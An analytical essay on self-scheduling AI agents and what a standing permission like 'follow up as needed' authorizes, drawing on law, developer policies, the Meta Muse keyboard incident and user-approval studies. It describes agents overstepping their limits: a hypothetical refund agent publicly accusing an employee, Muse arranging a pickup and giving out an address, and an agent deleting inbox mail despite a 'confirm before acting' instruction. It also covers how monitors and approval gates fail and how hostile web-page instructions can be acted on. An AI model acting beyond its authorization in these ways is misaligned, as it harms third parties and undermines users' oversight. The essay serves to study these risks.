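Copyright law has dealt with the question most directly. In 2006 Cablevision, an American cable company, announced a video recorder that would store programs on hard disks at the company's facility instead of in the customer's home. A customer picked a program from an on-screen guide, and when the program aired, the system copied it to disk space allocated to that customer. Film and television companies sued, and the case reached the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. The court's decision in *Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc.* (2008) depended on who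 made the copy.

The judges looked for "volitional conduct", roughly a willed act that causes the copy. Cablevision had designed, housed and maintained the system, and the customer had ordered it to copy a specific program. The court attributed the copy to the customer, reasoning that the person who presses the button on a home video recorder makes the recording, not the machine's manufacturer or owner. It found that keeping the machine in another building did not change this enough to matter.

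The customer might have been asleep when the program aired, so the ruling is hard to reconcile with the last-trigger or live-decision test. The trace-back test doesn't explain it either, because every copy also traces back to Cablevision's engineers. The factor that pointed to the customer was their choice of the particular program. The court contrasted the recorder with video on demand, where Cablevision selects the individual programs on offer and so has much more control over the content.

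As a result, Cablevision was not directly liable for the recordings. It might still have been liable for contributing to its customers' infringement, but the plaintiffs had given up that claim. The court also left open whether a company's contribution could be so great that it should be directly liable even though someone else made the copy.

The passage most relevant to case C concerns copy shops. When a professor gives course materials to a shop's staff, the shop makes the copies, not the professor. The Second Circuit saw a significant difference between asking a human employee, who then chooses to operate the machine, and commanding a system that "automatically obeys commands and engages in no volitional conduct".

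An agent in case B is on the photocopier's side of that line, since it only stores the time and task it was given. An agent in case C is harder to place. The refund agent did not automatically obey a command to publish a post, because nobody gave one. But it is not an employee either, and the court had no reason in 2008 to consider a machine that picks its own next task. The court treated the customer as the maker because an obedient system was carrying out the customer's specific order. That reason applies, more or less, to the mailbox checks but not to the post.

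A second case comes closer to a general permission. The Ninth Circuit's *Fox Broadcasting Company, Inc., et al v. Dish Network L.L.C., et al* (2014) concerned PrimeTime Anytime, a recorder feature from the satellite television company Dish. A subscriber selected "Enable" once, and by default the box then recorded the whole evening schedule of four networks every night and kept it for eight days. Dish set the start and end times each night and sometimes changed them, for example to include the 2012 Summer Olympics. The subscriber could no longer cancel a night's recording from 15 minutes before it started.

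The trial court thought Dish had more discretion than Cablevision, but found that the user, who had to enable the feature first, was the most significant cause of the copies. The Ninth Circuit agreed that the user made them, because Dish's program created a copy "only in response to the user's command". It added that Dish's control over timing and cancellation might matter to a secondary infringement claim, or perhaps even a direct one.

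That is quite good support for the view that the user starts the runs in case C. One standing instruction was enough for an open-ended series of nightly recordings, even though someone else chose the exact times. There are two reasons for caution. The Ninth Circuit was reviewing the refusal of a preliminary injunction, so it only had to decide whether the trial court had stayed within its discretion. And a subscriber who pressed "Enable" knew that every later run would record the evening's television. Dish chose when to start recording, but it couldn't have used that command for an unrelated task, such as writing to the newspapers.

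The law firm Fenwick's *Copyright Alert Fox v. Dish Summary Judgment Rulings* describes a controversy over whether the US Supreme Court's 2014 *Aereo* decision had silently overturned the volition cases. Project DISCO reports that when the Dish dispute returned to the trial court, the judge still treated the subscriber as the one who made the recordings. All of this is copyright law, and contract law has its own rules for agreements that software makes.

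### Whether an agent can be the user of its own later run

The rules so far assume that a person or company starts the run. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, also allows for an AI starting it, since the user who issues the initial request may be "human or AI". In their medical example, a chatbot that consults a specialized agent becomes that agent's user.

The refund agent wrote an instruction at the end of run 89 and read it at the start of run 90. If a chatbot becomes a user by sending a request to another agent, perhaps the refund agent becomes a user by sending one to itself. OpenClaw allows the later run to use a separate session and a different model, and in that case the handover looks a lot like one agent instructing another.

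The paper contains two reasons to reject this reading. First, the definition depends on the *initial* request, and Feng and colleagues hold that an agent does not become a user by following up on a request. Run 90 was a follow-up, at least in intention, so the user is still the person who wanted £180 back. Second, Feng and colleagues describe some users as "other agents", which suggests that they had two separate systems in mind. Case D is harder for the definition because the search of the bank statements was not a response to anyone's request, so either that run has no user or the agent is its own user.

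Feng and colleagues measure autonomy by how far an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, on five levels that range from the user as operator to the user as observer. Letting an agent count as its own user would undermine this scale, because its user would always be involved. At the fourth level, where the user approves consequential actions, the agent could approve its own. At the lowest level, where an agent acts only when a user invokes it, the agent could invoke itself every four hours and still be classed as least autonomous.

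The authors don't discuss this possibility, and their definition works well for the multi-agent systems they were describing. A small amendment would cover self-scheduling by specifying that an agent's own earlier output doesn't count as a user request, and that any chain of requests between agents must lead back to a person. But this amendment relies on the trace-back test and has all the same weaknesses. It identifies whose agent made the run, but not whether that person had any part in run 90.

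### Whether a self-scheduling agent acts only when asked

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of an early AI safety organization. One of his objections was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route, shows it and leaves the driving to a person. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky thought highly capable AI might be a tool, which would avoid many of the dangers the institute worried about.

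Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied the same year that a powerful planner could be dangerous even if it only displayed its plans, because people might be unable to judge a plan before following it. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which act for themselves are more useful, so there will be strong pressure to turn tools into agents. The spread of scheduling features seems to support Branwen, since a user who says "follow up as needed" wants the agent to act without asking each time.

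Karnofsky drew his line between showing and doing. By that standard, the refund agent stopped being a tool in its first run, when it wrote to the shop, and scheduling makes no difference. Self-scheduling is a problem for a looser version of the argument, which holds that a system that acts only when asked is a tool and therefore safer. The lowest autonomy level in Feng and colleagues is close to this. Agents at that level may suggest actions unprompted, but they carry them out only after the user approves. The user stays in charge of long-term planning, and someone is present to take responsibility when a mistake would be expensive or bring legal trouble.

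The looser claim is reassuring because it implies that a system would stop running if people stopped sending requests. It also implies that the system couldn't do more than people had time to ask for, and that somebody would usually be paying attention when it acted. Whether any of this is true of a self-scheduling agent depends on the test for what counts as being "asked".

Trace back makes it meaningless to claim that an agent acts only when asked. The refund agent could run for three weeks or three years, and its developer could still truthfully make that claim. The agent in case D would also qualify. If no agent can fail the test, passing it is no evidence of safety. The narrower version, which requires that the user asked for or allowed the later runs, does exclude case D, but it doesn't limit how many runs case C can produce or what they contain.

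The last-trigger test is much stricter, because an agent with any timers at all would fail it, and an auditor could check it from logs. But an agent could pass it and still cause its own runs. Suppose the refund agent gave up its timers and ran only when an email came in. It could email the shop, and an employee's reply would start the next run. The log would show a person behind every run. Outsiders with bad intentions could also start runs by emailing the agent.

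The live-decision test keeps the full meaning of the claim that a person started the run. However, a self-scheduling agent can meet it only by asking the user before each run, which turns its triggers into reminders to the user. That may be right for dangerous work, but a 3 pm reminder would be pointless if the agent had to ask the user before sending it.

Under the specification test, much of the claim that a person started the run still holds for cases A and B. Nobody is watching when the Friday summary runs, but somebody has already decided what it will do, and its purpose can't change from one Friday to the next. However, it has no end date, so the summaries could continue long after the person who wanted them has left the company. Anthropic gives a similar reason for expiring Claude Code's recurring tasks after seven days, which is to limit how long a forgotten loop can run.

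In case C, the claim holds only for what the user asked for, so it is roughly true of the mailbox checks and false of the accusation. The claim that a self-scheduling agent acts only when asked is meaningful only if the developer restricts the triggers the agent can create. A person would have to decide in advance the kind of task, how often it may run and when it ends, and code would have to enforce those limits.

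## What "follow up as needed" authorizes

The user who typed "follow up as needed" gave a blanket authorization, which is one permission, given in advance, for an open-ended set of later runs. It surely doesn't cover everything an agent might do to recover £180. Most disagreements about such a permission are about its scope, meaning the tasks, acts, people, costs and period it covers. People acted on one another's loosely worded instructions long before software could, and the law has fairly detailed rules for how much such instructions authorize.

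### How the law reads a vague errand

Agency law applies when one person, the principal, has a representative (lawyers say "agent") act for them. The standard American summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which is not a statute but which courts often follow. Under section 2.01 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a representative has actual authority for an act if, "at the time of taking action", they reasonably believe that the principal wants them to do it. That belief has to fit what the principal has communicated to them.

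The belief has to be reasonable when the representative acts, so a permission can cover run 2 of the refund example but not run 90. The belief also has to rest on the principal's own communications, so representatives can't widen their authority by writing notes to themselves. If the model ended run 89 by writing "find another way to put pressure on them", that note wouldn't expand what the user had permitted, even if the software put it where the user's messages normally go.

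Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* reproduces, extends authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Someone told to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, but not a gaming system. Vague instructions mean what a reasonable person in the representative's position would take them to mean in context. If the representative knows what the principal meant, that meaning applies instead.

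The casebook also includes a harder problem. A photographer authorizes a business manager to endorse and deposit checks, and the manager understands that this doesn't include making other agreements on the photographer's behalf. A magazine then sends a check with a line on the back stating that endorsing it releases all of the photographer's claims against the magazine. The manager may endorse checks, but under section 2.01 seems to have no authority to release the claims, since the manager doesn't believe the photographer wants that.

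Authority can also lapse without anyone withdrawing it. Under section 3.09, it ends when circumstances arise from which the representative should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. In the refund example, the shop had already paid the money to another card by day 15. The agent's authority to chase the shop had ended if a confirmation was in the mailbox, but it may well have continued after the payment if the agent had no way of finding out. Similarly, the user's death ends a representative's authority only once the representative has notice of it, and a program on a timer may never get that notice.

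These rules don't apply directly to software. Section 1.01 defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the representative agrees to act, and section 3.05 also refers to "any person". A program is not a person, so the refund agent isn't the user's agent in the legal sense. The rules are still a useful model if we ask what a reasonable human assistant with the same information would have believed, which is much easier to answer than what a language model believes.

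### Rules that developers have written

Developers have had to answer the same question for their products, and they disagree about which actions an agent may take if the user hasn't mentioned them.

OpenClaw's *Standing orders* explains how to give an agent "permanent operating authority" over a defined area of work. The user writes a file stating what the agent may do, when it should act, what needs a person's approval, and when it should stop and ask. In one example, the agent compiles and delivers a report every Friday but must not send it to anyone outside. In another, it can analyze financial transactions on its own, but it needs the owner's approval for recommendations and must immediately report any single item above $500.

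OpenClaw advises users to start with narrow authority and warns against instructions like "do whatever you think is best". By this standard, "follow up as needed" is a poor standing order because it doesn't specify who the agent may contact, what needs approval or when to give up.

The agent's authority can also grow. In OpenClaw's social media example, the owner reviews every post for the first 30 days, and then the agent has standing approval. A month of reviews is decent evidence of what the owner likes in an ordinary post, but much weaker evidence of whether the owner would approve the first post that accuses someone by name.

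If users put their standing orders in the recommended file, OpenClaw loads it in every session. OpenClaw also advises users to make each scheduled instruction refer to the orders instead of repeating them. A limit such as "write only to the shop" would then reach run 90 in its original wording, whereas a chain of rewritten instructions could change it. The limit would still be only text, so it would work only if the model followed it.

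Claude Code's rule for a bare `/loop` puts more weight on whether an action can be undone, since irreversible actions must continue something already authorized. According to Anthropic, Claude also doesn't start new initiatives outside the loop's built-in tasks. What the rule on irreversible actions excludes depends on how one describes what the user authorized. A public accusation doesn't continue an exchange of emails with the shop, but it arguably continues an effort to get the money back.

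The model that checks risky actions in Claude Code's auto mode follows a stricter rule. An action isn't authorized just because it relates to the user's goal. Anthropic says that "everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise". For example, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of branches, which are parallel versions of the code. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

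Auto mode sets aside some permissions the user has already given. If a user has allowed all shell commands, Claude Code drops that rule when it enters auto mode, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the checker. Narrow permissions, such as one for running a code formatter, still apply.

The checker still makes mistakes. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated a real sign of consent as covering the action. For instance, the user had said "Clean up the PR", which doesn't mention force-pushing (overwriting the shared history of the code), or had approved something similar before. Anthropic says it hasn't found a change to the checker's instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good. It gives no count of these misses, but the pattern suggests that recognizing a dangerous act is easier than judging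 how far a permission extends. Such a checker could easily make this mistake with "follow up as needed", since the user really did say it and the accusation really was an attempt to get the refund.

OpenAI wants the user and the agent to settle the scope before work starts. Its *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires a scope that both sides understand. This scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must stop for approval. In one example, a user tells the agent to book everything for a business trip to London. The agent first replies with a list of what it intends to book, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, and asks whether this is right.

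Every scope also needs a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope. The agent mustn't go outside the scope even if doing so seems best for the user, though it can ask for a wider one. OpenAI suggests recording these limits in a form that software can check, with fields for permitted tools, latest time and maximum cost.

Two other provisions are relevant to run 90. Under the first, the model's own earlier messages carry no authority, so an instruction from run 89 shouldn't count as an order. This protection fails if the scheduler mislabels the instruction as a user message. Under the second, when a user is having trouble with a peer, the agent can suggest how to handle it but may "in no circumstances" message the peer on its own initiative.

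In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves rather than ask about everything, while carefully controlling their effects on the outside world. The company admits that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

### The keyboard sale

In September 2026, a standing permission caused a dispute over scope outside coding. Meta had just launched Muse, a personal agent that keeps working after the user closes the app. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let it handle the sale of a used keyboard he had listed on Facebook Marketplace for 15 Canadian dollars. He gave Muse his building's address as the pickup location. According to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, Muse gave him the option to allow messages to buyers once or permanently, and he chose "Allow Always".

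Muse accepted a low offer, gave the buyer the address and arranged a pickup for that evening. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs what happened from Robb's screenshots. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 he got an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse apologized to him from Robb's account and told Robb what had happened.

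Robb at first said he hadn't approved any of this. After reviewing the records with Meta, he added that his permission had covered a reply template containing the address. In the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), he said he had assumed the agent would check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address, whatever permissions he had given. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Meta replied that a review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb says Meta also intends to make the permission prompt clearer. Meta did acknowledge a separate error, in which Muse suggested Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum for another item.

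Meta and Robb could both be right. SiliconANGLE describes a component of Muse called Sentinel, which checks each action against existing permissions and, if none applies, asks the user. Robb's choice of "Allow Always" covered sending a Marketplace message, but this message also committed him to a sale and a meeting, much as endorsing the magazine's check would have released the photographer's claims. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* makes a similar point, that letting an agent run a conversation doesn't mean approving every decision made in it.

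Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period. Robb needed a limit on what a message could commit him to. Limiting the service or the period wouldn't have helped, because an agreement to meet a stranger goes through the same service, on the same day, as an answer to "is this still available?"

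A friend with the same instructions, who had the pickup address and was handling the buyers, would probably feel free to give the address to someone who had agreed to buy, since that is what it is for. Accepting an offer is also defensible, as the casebook treats accepting bids as incidental to an auctioneer's job. But no sensible friend would set an evening, or tell the buyer that Robb would be in, without first asking whether he would be. Judged by what a friend would do, sharing the address, which got most of the attention, was better authorized than making the appointment.

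The runs in this case were probably not self-scheduled, because the buyer's messages seem to have prompted Muse's replies. But like the refund user, Robb gave permission once, and it then covered acts he hadn't pictured.

### For and against broad consent

One argument for reading these permissions generously is that people give them to avoid doing the follow-up themselves. A user who has to approve every reminder to a shop is still doing much of that work. OpenAI accepts that asking for confirmation at every step "would often be impractical". Users can't list all the steps in advance either, because what is needed depends on replies that haven't arrived yet. If the user says "as needed" and the agent treats almost nothing as permitted, it overrides the user's choice to rely on its judgment.

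A broad permission is also less risky if the user can withdraw it. Under section 3.10 of the Restatement, principals can, with a few exceptions, revoke a representative's authority despite any agreement between them, and the revocation takes effect once the representative has notice. Software can make this easy. A Claude Code user can ask in ordinary language to list scheduled tasks and cancel any of them, or turn the scheduler off with a single setting. On this view, a user who leaves the refund agent running for three weeks continues to consent.

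But people can only revoke what they know about, and nobody was reading the refund agent's instructions between runs, so the user's silence is poor evidence of approval. The controls may also do less than users expect. Pressing Esc stops a waiting Claude Code loop that sets its own intervals, but according to Anthropic it doesn't affect tasks the user scheduled by asking Claude directly.

Robb's attempt to withdraw permission apparently failed. Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, which retells The Guardian's report, says he told Muse to stop giving out his address and then asked some friends to test it. Muse gave the address to five more people. This is Robb's own account at second hand, but if it is accurate, those disclosures were unauthorized however the original permission is read. Telling a model to stop may not be enough if the permission remains stored.

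A second objection is that consent means little when it covers acts the person didn't foresee. Under section 8.06 of the Restatement, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as a representative secretly taking the other side of a deal, but only after the representative has disclosed the important facts. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a specified type of act that one could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. The section covers breaches of loyalty, so it doesn't make vague errands invalid. But its rationale applies more widely, since someone who can't picture what they are agreeing to hasn't really decided much. Robb could picture Muse answering questions about a keyboard, but he doesn't seem to have pictured a stranger waiting outside his building.

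Broad errands between people also have protections that an agent's runs lack. A human representative has a legal duty to stay within their authority, may have to pay for exceeding it, and usually cares about their reputation. These pressures encourage people to ask when they are unsure. Software faces none of them directly, so our habit of giving human assistants vague instructions is only a weak reason to give software vague instructions too.

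An agent's actions also affect people who never agreed to them. The keyboard buyer lost an evening and didn't know he was dealing with software. Robb later proposed labelling such messages "Sent By Muse", but one of OpenClaw's sample standing orders includes an instruction never to identify the agent as AI in public posts. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press for its story on Robb that an agent with access to someone's inbox also reads what friends and family wrote, and they may never have agreed to that.

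This last objection applies however specific the permission is, because other people's rights limit what a user can authorize. Even if the refund user had read and approved the accusation word for word, the shop employee still wouldn't have consented to it. But the broad permission did remove a chance for the user to consider the employee before the post went out.

On balance, the arguments for broad consent are good for timing and for repeating familiar steps. They are much weaker for a new kind of act, particularly one that is hard to undo or affects someone else. This suggests that a user can reasonably give an agent a lot of freedom over when to act but much less over what to do. Experiments are needed to find out whether asking the user about the rest works in practice.

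### The refund, act by act

"Follow up as needed" is vague mainly about timing. In ordinary English, "follow up" means getting back in touch about something unresolved, and "as needed" leaves the agent to judge when and how often. The agent's decision to create triggers is therefore probably among the best authorized things it did, but that authorization doesn't extend to whatever it did once a trigger had fired.

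The table applies three of the rules to four acts the agent might take. Anthropic wrote its check for coding work, so applying it to letters and posts is an extrapolation.

| Act | Agency law, by analogy | Anthropic's action check | OpenAI's agreed scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the mailbox | Covered until the agent should realize the matter is settled | Covered | Covered until the timer runs out |
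| Reminding the shop | Covered at a reasonable frequency | Probably covered, since the user asked for it | Covered within the agreed limits |
| Threatening to have the bank reverse the payment | Doubtful | Not covered | Only if the scope includes it |
| Accusing an employee in public | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The agent has to look for a reply to follow up sensibly, so checking the mailbox is incidental to the task. Every four hours is more often than a refund requires, but the extra checks use few resources and affect no one else. It is harder to say when the agent should stop. After two weeks without a reply, a careful assistant would also check whether the money had arrived, or ask the user to. An agent that repeats the same mailbox check 126 times may miss that the refund has arrived, which would have ended its permission to keep checking.

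A reminder email after a few days is almost exactly what the user asked for. An email every four hours would come to about 90 by day 15, and no reasonable assistant would think the user wanted that. But each email might look acceptable on its own, so a checker that considers one action at a time could approve all 90. The scope therefore also needs a limit on the total or the frequency. In OpenAI's suggested record, a rule such as "one email every three days" could go in the field for constraints on tools.

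Suppose the agent threatens the shop by saying that the user will ask the bank to reverse the payment. This may be lawful, and some users would want it, but others shop there often and would rather wait another month. The user would also have to either carry out the threat or back down. Since reasonable people would differ, the agent has little reason to believe that this user would agree, and it could easily ask. A threat to expose an employee by name is much further outside the permission, because it puts pressure on someone who may have had nothing to do with the delay.

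**Accusing in public.** The post isn't a follow-up in any ordinary sense, because it addresses the public and not the shop. Deleting it later wouldn't make readers forget it. It also accused a person of dishonesty when the agent's only evidence was that the shop hadn't replied. Even a generous reading of "as needed" doesn't cover the post, since it wasn't necessary for getting the refund and few people would expect an assistant to publish one. The post would be authorized only if the user's permission covered anything that might help recover the £180, and such a permission would also cover forging an invoice. The user may still be liable to the employee, because liability doesn't depend only on what the user authorized.

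## Asking the user before each run

The software could ask the user to approve each trigger when the agent creates it, or each run when it is due, instead of interpreting "follow up as needed". This per-trigger confirmation also seems to answer the question of who started the run, because a person approves each trigger or run.

Other controls limit what an agent can do. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) compared the mechanisms in research systems and products and found that only approval during a run pauses the agent while a person decides. How useful the pause is depends on whether anyone is there to answer and how carefully they read the request.

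### Three moments for asking

The software can ask when the agent sets up a schedule, when a run is due, or in the middle of a run, just before an act with consequences such as sending an email. For the refund example, the three moments compare as follows:

| When the software asks | Prompts in three weeks | What the user can know | What the user can't know yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent sets up the schedule | 1 | The task, the interval and the end date, if there is one | What the shop will do and how the agent will respond |
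| When each run is due | 126 | The stored instruction and anything that has happened since | What the agent will do once it has looked at the mailbox |
| Before each message or post | 8, if the agent reminds the shop every three days | The exact text and who will receive it | How people will react to it |

The eight prompts in the last row are for seven reminders and the public post. The count excludes the first letter to the shop because the user had just asked for it.

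A single prompt, as in the first row, is enough only if the agent proposes the whole series at once, such as "check the mailbox every four hours until the 30th". The refund agent sets its triggers one at a time, so asking about every new trigger would also take 126 prompts.

If asked on day 1, the user would probably have approved the schedule without thinking of a public accusation. A prompt when run 90 was due might have led them to discover the payment, but the model would not yet have written the accusation, so the prompt might only have read "Follow up with the shop". Of the three prompts, only one just before posting could have shown the user the employee's name.

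When Claude Code creates a one-off task, Anthropic has it tell the user what time the task will run. This informs the user rather than asking permission, because the trigger already exists by then, though an attentive user can still object.

### When nobody is there to answer

With a run every four hours, two of the six daily runs fall within any eight hours of sleep, or 42 of the 126 runs in total. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions in the software that connects a model to its tools, Joshi (2026) points out that "an approval request for nobody waits forever". A run due at night has to wait for the user, lapse, or proceed without an answer.

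Anthropic's Routines, which run on the company's servers, have no approval prompts during a run. In its desktop app, the user picks a permission mode when creating a scheduled task. Unofficial guides to the app report that a task in Ask mode stalls at the first tool it has no permission for, and that the session stays open so the user can approve the tool later.

Joshi reports, from memory of manual tests with no record of versions or dates, that four of five agent programs wait indefinitely for the user's answer. A request made at 1 am may be out of date by morning. In a self-scheduling chain, waiting also delays every later run, since run 90 has to take place before it can schedule run 91.

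If the request expires, the agent does nothing the user hasn't approved. But run 90 would then never create the trigger for run 91, so the agent would stop pursuing the refund, possibly without the user noticing. The software would have to set the next trigger itself or report that the chain had stopped. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents inside other programs, takes the second approach for unattended jobs. The operator decides in advance what the agent may do, and a run that attempts a denied operation "fails loudly".

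If the agent proceeds when the user doesn't answer, the work continues, but the prompt then only lets users object if they happen to be awake. Joshi warns that a scheduled task with the most permissive settings could read a web page containing hostile instructions and act on them with full access to the computer and the network.

Under Joshi's preferred rule, an unattended run can do what needs no approval, and the software immediately refuses anything else, with a message to the model that nobody is there. The 1 am mailbox check would go ahead, but the public post would not. A gentler version could save the draft post for the user to review in the morning. The drawback is that people have to design their scheduled tasks to work without asking. Joshi's advice comes mostly from building one program, and the catalogue marks the rule for absent users as "Believed", meaning its author has not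 fully tested it.

The software also has to detect whether anyone is present. If it marks a whole conversation as attended once the user types something, run 90 counts as attended because of a message from day 1. Joshi recommends deciding this separately for each run, based on the message that started it. This is essentially the last-trigger test, which works well here because the software only has to determine whether someone is present.

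### An instruction to ask is not a gate

Some users tell the agent to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a case that Fast Company reported, in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

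Her instruction was only text in the model's input, so nothing stopped the agent from deleting mail when the model didn't follow it. An enforced gate is code that blocks the action until a person answers. In a chain of self-scheduled runs, the gate also stays in place when the model rewrites its instructions.

Models are not very good at judging when to ask, either. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in simulations lasting seven to ten days, with simulated users who differed in how far they wanted the agent to go without approval. The best model, Claude Opus 5, matched the user's preference 52.4% of the time. Some preferences had to be inferred from earlier exchanges, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the agent disobeyed an explicit instruction. Still, these results are a poor basis for letting the model decide when to ask.

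A gate also needs a way to tell which acts to hold back. Yan built a gate that sits between an agent and its tools and uses a model to sort the tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. In a simulation where the user had forbidden a category, the sorting missed 14% of the tools in it and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Yan concludes that the sorting isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. For the refund agent, the developer could probably avoid this problem by hand-labelling the few tools that send mail or publish posts.

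### What people approve when an agent asks

Even a perfect gate only passes the decision to the user. Yan's main experiment tested how users make that decision. Each of the 113 participants, US residents who didn't work in the software industry, supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip.

Eleven of the actions were necessary for the user's goals. The other seven went beyond those goals, which Yan calls overreach. The assistant proposed calling the airport to confirm a flight, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading the user's bank transactions, reading their private messages, and posting publicly that they were travelling.

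Yan compared three designs. In one, participants allowed or denied every action. In another, a model allowed the actions it classified as fitting the request, and participants decided on the rest. In the third, participants first set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" separately for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approving every action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
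|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | about 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach prompts that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review did, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

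The rules had little effect because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which put off the decision until the action came up, and then they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under standing rules, users had approved 133, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without hindering the task. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". They didn't know what actions were coming, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious choice. Yan argues that "ask" is "not a neutral compromise", because it leads to a prompt that people often approve.

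The automated review flagged all seven actions that overreached, so in that group they went ahead only when a participant approved them. In all three designs, the main weakness was the person's answer.

It's unclear why people approved more under their own rules. Selection may be part of the reason, since anyone who had chosen "never" for a category got no prompts about it, so the people answering were more permissive. But selection can't explain the whole difference, because about 60% of all overreaching actions in this group went ahead, counting those the rules handled automatically, compared with 40% among people who decided on each action.

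The public post about travelling is the closest match to run 90. Participants who were asked to approve each action allowed the post 7 times out of 34. With automated review, participants allowed it 13 times out of 44, and with standing rules, 15 of the 31 who got a prompt allowed it. Presumably fewer people would allow an accusation against a named person, which is much more serious than news of a trip, but a prompt before posting would probably still not have stopped every user of the refund agent.

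Participants reported feeling in control with all three designs, including the one that protected them least, so a developer can't tell from users' satisfaction whether the prompts are working.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Nothing real was at stake, and Yan, the only author, decided what counted as overreach. Many participants may have actually wanted the call to the airport, which 84% to 100% of those asked approved. Because the standing-rules group was too small, Yan also added people to it without random assignment. Among the 94 participants from the randomized stage, the gap to approving everything was even larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had set rules.

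The experiment's main limitation for self-scheduled runs is that nothing in it ran on a schedule. Participants stayed at their screens for the whole session, about 11 minutes on average, and could answer each prompt as it appeared. Their answers may not reliably predict how someone would respond to a request that arrives at 1 am, or to the ninetieth request in 15 days.

### Anthropic's figures on approvals

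Anthropic has figures on many more people, but it published them to justify a product decision. In August 2026, it announced that new Claude Code sessions on several plans would use auto mode's model reviewer by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that this is safer than manual approval.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they apparently do object when they have something substantial to read.

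Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 testers hired through a research company. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

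The testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and they weren't working on their own projects. People probably take more care when their own files are at risk, but they might also pay more attention than usual when they know someone is watching, so it's hard to say which way the setting biases the result.

Real sessions provide some support. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and Anthropic used a model to grade the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

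If attention to scheduled runs declines in the same way, it would be low by the time the refund user was asked to approve run 90. That request would come after 89 others, and the testers were catching only about one dangerous command in 20 well before that point. But the testers saw all their prompts in a single session, while the refund user would get six a day. The breaks might restore some attention, or the user might become even more convinced that the requests are always about an empty mailbox.

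### What users say they want

Oh and colleagues also surveyed 30 students and professionals who were familiar with AI agents, using hypothetical scenarios. In one, an agent books language review sessions for a user who has told it to always get confirmation first. When one agent did the work correctly without asking and another asked but made a mistake, participants chose the one that asked in 68.3% of comparisons.

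Participants were much more forgiving of unnecessary questions. When the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking, only 15.0% chose an agent that complied but produced flawed work. The rest preferred one that asked anyway and produced correct work. Repeated questions can still annoy people, and one participant stopped trusting an agent after it twice asked for approval despite being told not to.

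Users trusted an agent less when it ignored their wishes about asking, even if it did the work correctly. On a five-point scale, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent stopped respecting those wishes, and rose by only 1.27 points when an agent went back to respecting them. This suggests that developers can't count on a later apology to restore the lost trust.

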